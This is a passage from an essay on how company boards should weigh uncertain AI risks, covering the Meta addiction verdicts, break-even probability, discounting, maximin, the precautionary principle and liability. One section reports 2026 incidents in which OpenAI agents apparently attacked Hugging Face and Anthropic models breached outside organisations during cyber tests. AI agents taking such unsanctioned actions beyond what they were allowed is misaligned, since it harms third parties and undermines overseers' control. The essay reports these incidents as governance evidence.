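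A second Los Angeles trial, involving two teenagers, was due to begin in November. Snap, the last defendant, settled just before the trial, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. That leaves one jury verdict on an individual's injuries, now under appeal, and more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's state courts.

The verdicts are also imperfect evidence about recommendation systems. A 1996 US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawyers in Los Angeles concentrated on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. The New Mexico judge accepted that Meta's algorithms were addictive. But he held that Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech prevented him from ordering changes to them, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds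 ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The law had been uncertain for years and was still being clarified in August 2026, when a federal appeals court told Meta that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from suit, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports.

The 14 years reflect how long the courts took, but the harm could have been visible inside the company much earlier. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that Meta's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company admitted publicly. If he is right, people inside Meta could see the harm during the period that looked quiet to outsiders. A board that waits for a court ruling may learn of a harm only after its own researchers, the newspapers and the customers do.

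A cynical director could instead conclude that $17 billion over ten years is a small sum for the company. Spread evenly, it is $1.7 billion a year, less than 3% of the roughly $60 billion profit for 2025 reported in WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". On the figures so far, which leave out the children's losses, shareholders probably did well out of the years before the verdicts. But thousands of cases remain, and the privacy penalty alone equals about five months' profit.

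### The agent incidents of 2026

AI developers have faced shorter delays. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents at OpenAI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August.

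Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. The dates don't show when Anthropic's staff first noticed. If they had not noticed by June, they would have told a director who asked that month, in good faith, that no model had reached an outside system.

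The first account of an incident may also understate the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers at the labs had come to see the problem as longer-running and more widespread than they first thought. Axios also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. That figure is useful because it comes from people watching for such actions, but a board would need to know the number of test runs to calculate a failure rate.

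These incidents happened at developers during testing and came to light within days or months. A deployer using the same models would usually learn of such an incident from the developer or the press, and would find no sign of it in its own record of months without incidents.

### Whether an unspecified risk can justify refusing anything

A chief executive might reasonably object that every new product could have an effect nobody has thought of, and so could every decision not to launch one. If "we don't know what it might do" is a reason to refuse the insurer's assistant, it was also a reason to refuse the telephone. If a director can block a proposal by raising an unspecified risk, no evidence can change the outcome. The assistant could also have unknown benefits, perhaps including customers who buy cover only because it explained the cover to them.

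An unspecified risk can't help a board choose between options, because the bare possibility of harm applies equally to all of them. But that isn't a reason to ignore every harm the board can't put a number on. There is no agreed probability that the AI assistant will promise cover that doesn't exist, for example, but the risk is specific enough that someone can say how it would happen, which customers would suffer and what the evidence would look like.

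A risk deserves the board's time when someone can describe such a path from the system to the harm, and the harm could be irreversible or large compared with the company. It deserves more if the harm could spread to many customers before anyone noticed. The company should also be able to do something useful about it, such as run a test whose result could change the decision, or take a precaution that costs little compared with the possible loss. The false promises meet all these conditions, since the possible loss is three times the insurer's equity and staff can check for the fault in a week.

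This standard can be too strict. In 2012, no two-week test could have shown convincingly what Instagram would do to a child over ten years. A board that required such a test before discussing the risk would never have discussed it. When there is a believable path to serious harm but no quick test, directors can still ask for a slow test to begin, because a holdout group or long-term study can't be started retrospectively. They can also ask the person raising the concern what finding would make her drop it. If she has no answer after a fair chance to think about it, the board can note the concern and move on.

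This process can't cover harms that nobody has described. A company can prepare for them only in general ways, by keeping the conversation logs, giving customers and staff somewhere to report odd behaviour, and making sure someone reads the reports. The insurer would want most of this anyway to handle ordinary complaints.

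## Rules for weighing a known gain against an unknown loss

Even after someone has described how an AI system could do serious harm, directors have to weigh that harm against the system's profit. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that when people have no probabilities to work with, they assume the present will continue, trust that today's prices already reflect the future, and copy everyone else. The insurer's board might rely on four good years, its share price and its rivals' use of assistants. Keynes thought these "pretty, polite techniques, made for a well-panelled Board Room" were liable to collapse, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024).

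There are more explicit rules. They give different answers about the insurer's assistant, partly because each needs different information.

### Expected value and the break-even probability

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In the invented example, let G be the five-year gain, L the loss and p the chance that the assistant has the defect. The insurer earns G either way, so:

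expected value of running the assistant = G − p × L

If the chance of a defect is 1%, the expected gain is $190 million ($250 million minus $60 million). If it is 10%, the expected loss is $350 million. The break-even probability is G ÷ L, or $250 million divided by $6 billion, which is about 4.2%. If only expected value matters, the board should run the assistant when the chance of a defect is below 4.2% and withdraw it when the chance is above.

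The directors therefore don't have to agree on a probability, only on whether it is above or below 4.2%. If one adviser says 0.5% and another says 3%, their estimates differ sixfold but lead to the same vote. If the estimates run from 1% to 15%, the disagreement matters, and the board can pay to narrow it, perhaps by having staff read more transcripts. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses this kind of analysis for government agencies that have to decide without being able to measure all the costs and benefits. Sunstein's 2024 essay gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion. The regulation is worth having wherever in that range the benefits fall, since even the lowest figure exceeds the cost.

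The board has to recalculate the break-even probability as time passes. By the end of year four, the insurer has earned $200 million, which it keeps whatever the board decides. Another year brings in only $50 million. If withdrawing the assistant now would still prevent the whole loss, the break-even for year five is $50 million ÷ $6 billion, or about 0.8%. A director whose estimate had fallen from 10% to about 2% after four quiet years would be right to feel reassured, but under this rule she should still vote to stop. If the assistant had already made most of its false promises, stopping would prevent less of the loss, and the break-even would be higher.

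Some directors will say they can't tell whether the probability of the loss is above or below 4.2%. Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis works only when the uncertainty has limits. If an AI developer's new model could do anything from no harm to catastrophic harm, and its benefits are just as uncertain, the board can't calculate a break-even probability. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014), a response to Sunstein's article, notes that he suggests using other regulatory benefits as benchmarks, such as the value that US regulators put on preventing a death. Similarly, what rivals have paid to settle mis-selling claims could help an insurer estimate the size of a loss, but not its probability.

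In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. People who say they can't put a probability on a terrorist attack still take the subway, so they must think the chance is tiny. By the same reasoning, a director who votes to run the assistant is acting as if the chance of a defect were below 4.2%, even if she says she doesn't know the chance.

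Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He is right that a number inferred from a vote isn't evidence about the assistant. But Phillips-Robins is right that a board can't avoid the choice, and it helps to state the number the vote implies because somebody can then challenge it.

Expected value is also very sensitive to extreme losses. Suppose that one time in ten the defect would cost $60 billion instead of $6 billion. The average loss from a defect rises to $11.4 billion, and the break-even falls to about 2.2%. A still rarer and larger loss would lower it again. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are more common than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins, who favours calculating costs and benefits, warns against relying on the numbers alone in such cases and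 wants agencies to give their reasons in words as well, and directors could ask for the same.

### Discounting

So far, a dollar in year five has counted the same as a dollar today. Companies normally discount later sums, because money they have now can earn a return. If the yearly rate is r, an amount due in t years has a present value of:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

Discounted at 10% a year, the five annual profits of $50 million are worth about $190 million today, if each arrives at the end of its year. The $6 billion loss in year five is worth about $3.7 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 4.2% to about 5.1%. If the assistant runs for the same five years but the loss doesn't arrive until year twenty, the loss has a present value of about $892 million. The break-even is then about 21%, so a board could approve the assistant even if it believed there was a one-in-five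 chance of losing three times what the company is worth.

The break-even for the year-twenty loss depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, it is about 7%. Companies often use a higher rate for risky projects, which is a reasonable way to be cautious about uncertain profits. But applying that higher rate to an uncertain loss is incautious, because it makes the loss look smaller on account of its risk.

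Discounting makes sense for a bill that a company will have to pay, if the company saves the money to pay it. If the insurer invested $892 million at 10%, it would have $6 billion in twenty years. But the assistant earns only $250 million in total, and if the insurer pays that out in dividends, it will have saved nothing toward the bill.

Discounting harm to people in the same way is more controversial. At 10% a year, one death today counts as much as 6.7 deaths in twenty years or about 117 in fifty. Critics object that the date of an injury is no reason to care less about it. A customer who loses her home in year twenty loses as much as one who loses it in year one. Money can be discounted because it can be invested to earn interest, but that reasoning doesn't apply to her suffering.

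Defenders of discounting have a good reply, which is that without it a company could have reason to put off preventing injuries forever. Suppose a company can prevent one serious injury for every $1 million it spends, whether it spends the money now or later. If it first invests the $1 million at 10%, it can prevent 1.1 injuries after one year and 1.21 after two. If a later injury counts as much as one today, the company should always wait another year. Discounting injuries at the same rate as money removes the reason to wait.

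This argument depends on prevention costing no more later, which is often untrue. The insurer can correct a false promise with a phone call before a flood, but not afterwards. The chance that a future harm never happens belongs in the estimate of its probability. Some people also use that chance as a reason to discount the harm, but a board that does both counts it twice.

A board can discount the company's cash flows and show beside them the undiscounted number of people expected to be harmed each year. The directors would then have to weigh money against injuries by judgement. This is uncomfortable, but combining the two into a single discounted total involves the same comparison and makes it harder to see.

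### Maximin and minimax regret

Two older rules use no probabilities. Under maximin, the board looks at the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, it looks at how much it could miss out on by choosing wrongly:

regret = best result available in that situation − result of the chosen option

The board then chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. For the insurer, in millions of dollars:

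| Option | Result if sound | Result if defective | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the assistant | +250 | −5,750 | −5,750 | 5,750 |
| Withdraw it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |

A board following either rule would withdraw the assistant, even if the gain were much larger. Under maximin it would refuse any gain smaller than the $6 billion loss, and under minimax regret any gain smaller than half the loss, or $3 billion. The rules therefore give different answers for a gain of $4 billion. A board using maximin would withdraw the assistant because running a defective one would cost the company a net $2 billion. A board using minimax regret would run it, because that $2 billion is less than the $4 billion the company would forgo by withdrawing a sound one. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that different writers have used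 each rule to explain what precaution means, even though the rules can conflict.

Maximin judges each option by its worst possible outcome. A board that applied it to everything would sell almost nothing, because almost any product could conceivably cost more than it earns. A biscuit company, for example, could poison its customers. It seems absurd to refuse $5.9 billion because of a $6 billion loss that might have a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

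Economists made a similar objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice: only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow it. Sunstein thinks this misses the point because maximin is meant for people who don't have a probability, and "one in a million" is a probability. If the biscuit company has good figures on food poisoning, it has no reason to use maximin.

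Rawls thought maximin suited only special circumstances. The chooser should have no reliable probabilities, should care little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and should face a possible outcome she could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The insurer comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It has no reliable probability for the defect, and the loss would be three times its equity. If its other business is healthy, it can also manage without $50 million a year. An AI developer that earns nearly all its revenue from one frontier model could not easily manage without that revenue, so maximin fits its case less well.

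Sunstein objects that these conditions make the rule trivial, since anyone would give up a gain they hardly care about to avoid a possible catastrophe. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what the board would give up to avoid it. In one of his examples, a new technology might bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which seems foolish. The insurer, by contrast, is weighing a modest gain against an enormous loss, so maximin is a much more reasonable guide.

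Directors may favour a worst-case rule for different reasons, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains. One director may be unable to give a precise probability and choose to assume the odds are bad. Another may have a probability but give extra weight to bad outcomes. A reliable test showing a 1% chance of a defect might change the first director's vote but not the second's, so it is worth finding out their reasons before paying for the test.

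Minimax regret can also change a board's choice between two options when a third is added, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose a consultant proposes an enormous expansion that would make $7 billion if the assistant is sound and lose $20 billion if it isn't. Nobody on the board wants this. But the best available result if the assistant is sound is now $7 billion, so the largest regret from withdrawing it rises to $7 billion, while the largest regret from running it as planned is $6.75 billion. A board following the rule would now run the assistant instead of withdrawing it. A defender of the rule could reply that boards should calculate regret only from options they would seriously consider. That is sensible, but whoever draws up the list of options can then influence the choice.

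### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has weak and strong forms. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes examples of both. Governments agreed to a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

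Under the weak form, the insurer's board can't refuse to have staff read 500 transcripts on the grounds that nobody has proved the defect exists. This is plainly right, but it doesn't settle whether to keep running the assistant. Under a strong form, the board withdraws the assistant until management shows that it poses no appreciable risk. Whether the assistant returns then depends largely on what evidence the board accepts, since no sample can rule out all risk.

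Sunstein describes four versions in between, which the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. Regulators may act despite uncertainty, keep an activity well below the level at which harm appears, require the best available safeguards, or ban the activity until its supporters show that it is safe. An insurer could follow the best-safeguards version by having staff approve the assistant's answers about what a policy covers and letting it answer everything else on its own.

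Sunstein thinks the weak forms of the precautionary principle are sensible but the strong form is paralysing, because inaction also carries risk. If the insurer withdraws the assistant, some customers may never learn that their policies exclude floods, and the staff who replace it may make mistakes. Management can't prove that withdrawal is harmless either, so the strong form forbids both running the assistant and withdrawing it. He argues that people overlook this because they focus on one risk at a time.

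One attempted solution is to consider only threats with enough evidence behind them. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. This requirement excludes far-fetched threats, but Steel points out that it doesn't remove the contradiction, because the harm from a precaution may be realistic too.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which has two parts, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency roughly means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

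The insurer's board could, for example, decide to take precautions against any realistic threat to the company's survival. The possible $6 billion loss is such a threat and losing $50 million a year is not, so the principle no longer applies to both. If having staff approve answers about cover would prevent the $6 billion loss, the board should prefer that to a complete withdrawal.

This is a good reply to the charge of paralysis, though it depends on where the board sets the threshold. If a rival's assistant could put the insurer out of business, withdrawal would also threaten the insurer's survival, and the contradiction would return. The academic dispute also continues, and *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) defends the principle against another critic, Martin Peterson.

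Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence restrictions. A board could adopt this scale almost unchanged, but the board would then act too late on a defect that takes years to surface.

### Robust decision making

The rules so far compare a given set of options. Robust decision making is a way to look for a better option, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it isn't the best in any of them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the purpose as making better decisions instead of better predictions.

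*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, from the research organisation RAND, sets out a four-step cycle. Decision-makers first agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to work out how each option would perform in many different futures. Next, they search the results for the conditions under which an option fails. Finally, the decision-makers compare the trade-offs and either choose an option or improve one and repeat the cycle.

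A small version for the insurer fits in a table. It adds a limited assistant, which passes every question about policy coverage to staff, and the possibility that rivals' assistants attract the insurer's customers. All figures are invented five-year results in millions of dollars.

| Future | Run in full | Run with limits | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, rivals weak | +250 | +150 | 0 |
| Sound, rivals strong | +250 | +100 | −200 |
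| Defective, rivals weak | −5,750 | −150 | 0 |
| Defective, rivals strong | −5,750 | −200 | −200 |

Suppose the board counts an option as acceptable in a given future if its result is within $200 million of the best available in that future. The full assistant passes only if it is sound, and withdrawal passes only if the assistant is defective. The limited assistant is never the sole best choice, but it passes in all four futures, so directors who strongly disagree about the chance of a defect could still all vote for it.

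The analysts then look for what would make this option fail. In the table, the assumed cost of a defect in the limited assistant is $300 million. If it were above $350 million, the limited assistant would no longer be acceptable where rivals are weak, because withdrawal would be more than $200 million better. The board now knows to investigate how often the assistant answers questions about cover that it should have passed on.

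For this to work, management must explain how each option leads to profits and losses, give a range for each uncertain figure and say where the ranges came from. It must also include scenarios in which its own project fails. The board itself should set the standard for an acceptable result before it sees the findings. An insurer could do a basic version in a spreadsheet, while an AI developer considering a frontier model might need specialists and would still struggle to model some of the harms.

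The main weakness is that somebody has to choose the futures. Leaving one out means treating it as too unlikely to matter, so the method still depends partly on judgments about probability. An option that succeeds in nine futures out of ten doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of success, because the futures may not be equally likely, and management could add several similar optimistic ones. In a presentation on the method, Lempert (2020) acknowledges that scenarios chosen by experts can be biased or inconsistent and can fail to anticipate surprises. He recommends having a computer generate many cases and search for the ones that matter to the decision. This makes it harder to leave out an awkward combination of assumptions, but the computer can't include a harm that nobody has put in the model.

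### Ruin

Ruin is a loss that leaves a company with no further decisions to make. A $6 billion loss would put the insurer out of business unless somebody rescued it, and because shareholders can lose no more than their stake, other people would bear the rest. The insurer could recover from missing the $250 million gain, but not from ruin. An expected-value calculation ignores this difference and counts the loss as only 24 times as bad as the missed gain.

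Suppose the chance of a defect is 3%, below the break-even. The expected value of running the assistant is then $250 million minus $180 million, or $70 million. If 100 identical insurers each ran a separately built assistant, about 97 would make $250 million and about three would fail. The average would be $70 million per insurer, but no insurer would receive that amount.

The difference grows when one company keeps taking such risks. If the insurer approves ten unrelated products, one after another, and each has a 3% chance of ruining it, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%. After 23 such products, it is more likely than not to have failed. Each approval had a positive expected value when the board voted on it. The sum of those values grows with each product, but the company can't collect the later gains once it has failed.

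The products may also share a weakness. If an insurer uses the same supplier's model to sell policies, assess claims and set prices, one defect could damage all three at once. Directors who review each product separately may accept three small risks without noticing that together they threaten the company. They should assess the risk of ruin across the whole company, including its borrowing and any contracts it couldn't afford to keep.

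The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom Sunstein quotes, argue against exposing an entire system to something whose potential harm nobody understands. The scale of exposure matters because a defect that reaches a small share of the insurer's customers could be expensive without ruining the company.

A chief executive could fairly reply that no company can eliminate every chance of ruin, and that competitors would probably ruin one that tried. Insurance regulators accept this. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's losses with 99.5% confidence, which leaves a 0.5% annual chance of failure, or about 2.5% over five years. If the insurer's board used the same limit, an AI assistant with a 2% chance of ruining the company over five years would take up about four-fifths of it, leaving little room for storms, bad investments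 and other causes of bankruptcy.

### Matching the rule to what the board knows

No single rule covers all these cases. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no consensus on how to analyse uncertain catastrophic outcomes. But a board can choose sensibly among the rules if it first identifies what it doesn't know.

Expected value is the right rule when the company has measured how often something goes wrong and could survive the result. Lempert, who favours robust decision making, agrees that traditional methods work well when uncertainty is limited. The insurer can use expected value to decide how much to spend on reducing misquoted premiums, and any further caution would waste money.

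When directors have only a rough range for the probability of harm, they should calculate the break-even probability and see whether the whole range falls on one side of it. If the harm would come late, they should repeat the calculation with a lower discount rate. If the range includes the break-even probability, the decision depends on the missing information, so the board should look for more evidence or a safer version of the product.

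When nobody can defend even a range of probabilities for the loss, its size matters more. If the company would survive the loss, robust decision making is usually better than maximin because it also considers what the company would lose by being too cautious. If the company would not survive the loss but can manage without the gain, maximin is reasonable. The hardest case is a developer or deployer that might fail with the system and might also fail without it. Neither maximin nor precaution settles that case, so the directors have to use their judgement and explain it.

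Most boards will face a mixture of these situations, and a floor can help. Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose how a group should share its income. Most wanted the highest average, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. A board can similarly reject any option that carries more than a small, agreed chance of ruin, then choose the one with the highest expected value from the rest. If management can't show that an option meets the limit, the board should reject it.

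Under this approach, the insurer's directors would reject the full assistant for now because management can't show that the chance of a ruinous defect is small enough. They could accept the limited assistant. With weak rivals, it would earn $150 million and a defect would cost $300 million, so the break-even probability of a defect is 50%, and the company would survive the loss.

A board cannot use any of these rules to weigh a harm that nobody has thought of, but it can prepare for one by keeping more capital than the known risks require and by not spending the profits from the assistant as though they were certain to last.

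## Losses that fall on outsiders or on later shareholders

The break-even probability of 4.2% is based on the whole $6 billion loss, but the insurer's shareholders would pay only part of it. Under limited liability, they don't owe the company's unpaid debts, so the most they can lose is their $2 billion of equity. The other $4 billion would fall on customers whose claims go unpaid, on lenders and perhaps on taxpayers.

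### What shareholders stand to lose

If the insurer pays out its profits as dividends each year, the shareholders' own calculation is:

break-even for shareholders = $250 million ÷ $2 billion = 12.5%

If the company keeps the profits instead, they disappear with everything else when it fails, and the figure drops to about 11%.

Suppose the chance of a defect is 8%. Shareholders can expect to gain $90 million by running the assistant, which is $250 million minus 8% of $2 billion. Everybody else can expect to lose $320 million, which is 8% of $4 billion. The combined result is an expected loss of $230 million, but a board that looked only at its shareholders' returns would still run the assistant.

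The same thing can happen at the end of year four. One more year of profit is worth $50 million, so the break-even chance of a defect is 2.5% counting only shareholders' losses and 0.8% counting all losses. A director who puts the chance at 2% would therefore continue the assistant if she counted only shareholders' losses and stop it if she counted them all.

The gap grows as the company's equity shrinks. With equity of $500 million, shareholders would break even at a 50% chance of the defect. With $250 million or less, they would not lose money on balance by running the assistant even if the defect were certain. A small AI developer with little equity could be in this position if many other companies build its model into their products.

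Companies are usually more careful than this arithmetic suggests. Executives lose their jobs and reputations when a company fails, and they can't spread that risk as shareholders can. A large company can also pay for most of the harm it does. But an AI developer's market value is a poor guide to how much the developer could pay, because that value depends on future sales, and a disaster that led to an enormous bill would probably wipe out many of those sales.

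### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court award in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. One result is that companies take on too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

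Companies whose assets are smaller than the losses they could cause also take too little care. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, L the loss and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises x + p(x) × L. If y is less than L, a company that considers only its average result minimises x + p(x) × y instead. It therefore spends too little on safety, and may spend nothing if it has very few assets.

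Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurer could spend $80 million over five years to have staff check the assistant's answers, cutting the chance of a defect from 5% to 2%. The table gives the expected five-year results in millions of dollars.

| Whose result, and under what law | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −50 | +50 |
| Shareholders, if the company must pay for any harm | +150 | +130 |
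| Shareholders, if it pays only when careless | +150 | +170 |

The assistant is worth running only with the checks. Yet under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, shareholders do better without them, because they would pay the whole $80 million for the checks while most of the benefit would go to other people. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the checks protect shareholders from the entire $2 billion loss and are worth buying. Shavell concludes that this makes the problem milder under negligence.

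Under a negligence rule, customers harmed by a defect that careful checks had missed would receive no compensation. Courts would also have to define proper care, which is harder for an AI system that the supplier changes every few months than for a boiler.

### Making the company face the whole loss

The law could require the insurer to buy liability insurance for the full $6 billion from another company, the underwriter.

 

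A fairly priced premium would be $300 million without the checks and $120 million with them. The insurer would then expect to lose $50 million if it skipped the checks and to gain $50 million if it did them, so its interest would match everyone else's.

Few companies in this position would buy such cover voluntarily. Two-thirds of the premium would pay for losses that the insurer's shareholders would never bear. Compulsory cover also works only if the underwriter can tell how careful its customer is. If it can't, it charges the same premium whether or not the customer is careful, and the insurer saves $80 million by dropping the checks. Shavell notes that an underwriter can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. An underwriter could confirm that staff approve each answer about cover, but would struggle to judge how carefully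 a developer had trained its model.

Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, as the Solvency II rules do for European insurers. This can keep out companies that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) returned to both remedies in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* and found the same trade-off.

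Courts or legislators can also extend liability to those who control the company, such as a parent company, a dominant shareholder or the managers. This works best when they have assets of their own and can change what the company does. Managers can change a great deal, but no executive could pay $4 billion, which is one reason Shavell also considers criminal penalties. Those penalties can make managers too cautious. A manager who faces prison if the assistant fails and receives only a modest bonus if it succeeds may reject a product that would have helped almost everyone.

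Borrowing can make the original problem worse. If the insurer borrows against its best assets, pays the cash to shareholders and then fails, the lenders may be repaid first and the injured customers get what remains. Ranking the customers' claims ahead of the lenders' would give lenders a reason to ask about the assistant before they lend.

A regulator could order the insurer to do the checks. That deals directly with how much care the insurer takes, but the insurer still wouldn't pay for any remaining harm, and the regulator would have to know which checks work. Shavell thought several remedies should be used together because each has defects.

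### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a company that could pay every claim can leave other people with losses, because many of those it harms never bring a claim. Such losses are externalities, which are effects that the party causing them neither pays for nor gets paid for. The usual example is a factory that saves money by using a dirtier process while its neighbours breathe the smoke.

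The insurer's assistant could do something similar. Suppose fraudsters practise on it until they can write convincing false claims, then send those claims to other insurers, which have to spend an extra $60 million a year on detecting them. The assistant earns its owner $50 million a year, so its overall effect is a loss of $10 million a year, even if it has no defect. The insurer's accounts would not show this loss.

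Externalities can also be positive. If people use the assistant to learn what flood cover is and then buy a policy elsewhere, the insurer has helped them without earning anything from it. A company that ignores such benefits will do too little of what produces them, just as ignoring harm to outsiders leads it to do too much of what causes the harm. A board that counts only the harms will therefore underestimate the assistant's net value to outsiders.

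Workers are a harder case, since they have a contract with the company but little say in what it buys. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks at companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, and describes boards replacing staff with AI to cut costs. If the insurer's $50 million of profit included $20 million in wages it no longer paid, that $20 million would be partly a transfer from staff to shareholders. It would be a gain to the economy only to the extent that the staff found other useful work.

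### Investors who also own the companies that get hurt

Some of the people harmed by the insurer's assistant may own shares in the insurer. A pension fund that owns 1% of every insurer would gain $500,000 a year from the assistant but lose $600,000 a year through the rivals' extra costs, so it would prefer the insurer to switch the assistant off.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in court that Meta's directors owed duties to their shareholders as diversified investors, who spread their money across many companies, and so had to consider the effect of Meta's business on the whole economy. In June 2023, institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of them are legally required to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, held about $67.6 billion of its stock and would gain if Meta did well at other companies' expense.

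The complaint relied on press reports, based on Meta's internal documents, that changing Facebook's algorithm to favour reshared posts raised engagement, and that staff warned the change had made the site "an angrier place". McRitchie also pointed out that Meta had cited $5 billion of safety spending but spent $44 billion buying back its shares in 2021, and that its executive pay depended only on the company's own financial results.

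The Delaware judge Laster (2024) dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* because directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in the company those directors oversee. He assumed the factual allegations were true, as courts do on a motion to dismiss. He took the problem of externalities seriously but thought corporate law was a poor tool for it, since companies could avoid stricter Delaware duties by incorporating in another state.

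The economic case for McRitchie's view is fairly good. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Laster cites, argued that a diversified investor has a stake in the whole economy and doesn't want one company to profit at another's expense. Such an investor gains nothing when one company takes $50 million from a rival. The argument applies strongly to AI because a few developers supply models to a large share of the companies in an ordinary pension fund.

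Some of the objections are practical. Richard Booth, another scholar cited in the judgment, notes that investors hold different portfolios and directors can't know which portfolio to serve. The insurer's board would have to estimate the assistant's effect on thousands of other companies when it can't yet estimate the effect on its own customers.

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock raise the more troubling objection that what benefits a portfolio can harm the public. If every insurer had the same diversified owners, the insurers would all gain by competing less and charging more. The fund's members would profit as investors at policyholders' expense. Portfolio returns also don't reflect everyone's losses. A teenager harmed by a chatbot may own no shares, and her distress barely affects the stock market.

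Counting a diversified owner's other holdings therefore helps reveal costs that the company has moved elsewhere, but it is a poor substitute for counting the people harmed. Laster adds that founders can write a duty to diversified investors into the company's charter if they want one. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) stresses that, under the ruling, boards may still choose to consider these effects even when they are not obliged to.

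### Whom directors may favour

Under shareholder primacy, the model that ordinary Delaware corporations follow, directors run the company for the benefit of its shareholders and treat everyone else's interests as a means to that end. Laster writes that directors still can and should consider effects on society when these bear on the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah won't prosper for long. Defenders of shareholder primacy also value having a single goal to judge directors against, because a board that serves everybody can excuse almost any decision by naming someone who benefited.

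Delaware law forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law, even when the profit exceeds the fine. The director who thought $17 billion a small price for Meta's years of growth could not lawfully use that comparison to plan the next violation. The model leaves outsiders most exposed to harm that is lawful or that no law yet covers. Leo Strine, Delaware's former chief justice, long argued that the answer was stronger regulation of externalities, although he has since become more sympathetic to changing corporate law as well.

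In the United Kingdom, *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* requires a director to do what she believes in good faith will most likely promote the company's success for its members (shareholders) as a whole. She must also "have regard" to other matters, including long-term consequences, employees, the community and the environment. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on Individual Duties* (2006), call this "enlightened shareholder value" and warn directors against treating the list as a formality. But shareholders still come first, and directors decide how much weight to give each matter.

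ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tested this duty by asking the High Court for permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf over their handling of climate risk. Mr Justice Trower (2023) refused in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*. He rejected the charity's attempt to derive specific duties, such as giving climate risk "appropriate weight", from the general one, because imposing them would have meant telling the directors how to manage the business. A court would probably also refuse permission to a shareholder who thought an insurer's board had given too little weight to a possible AI defect.

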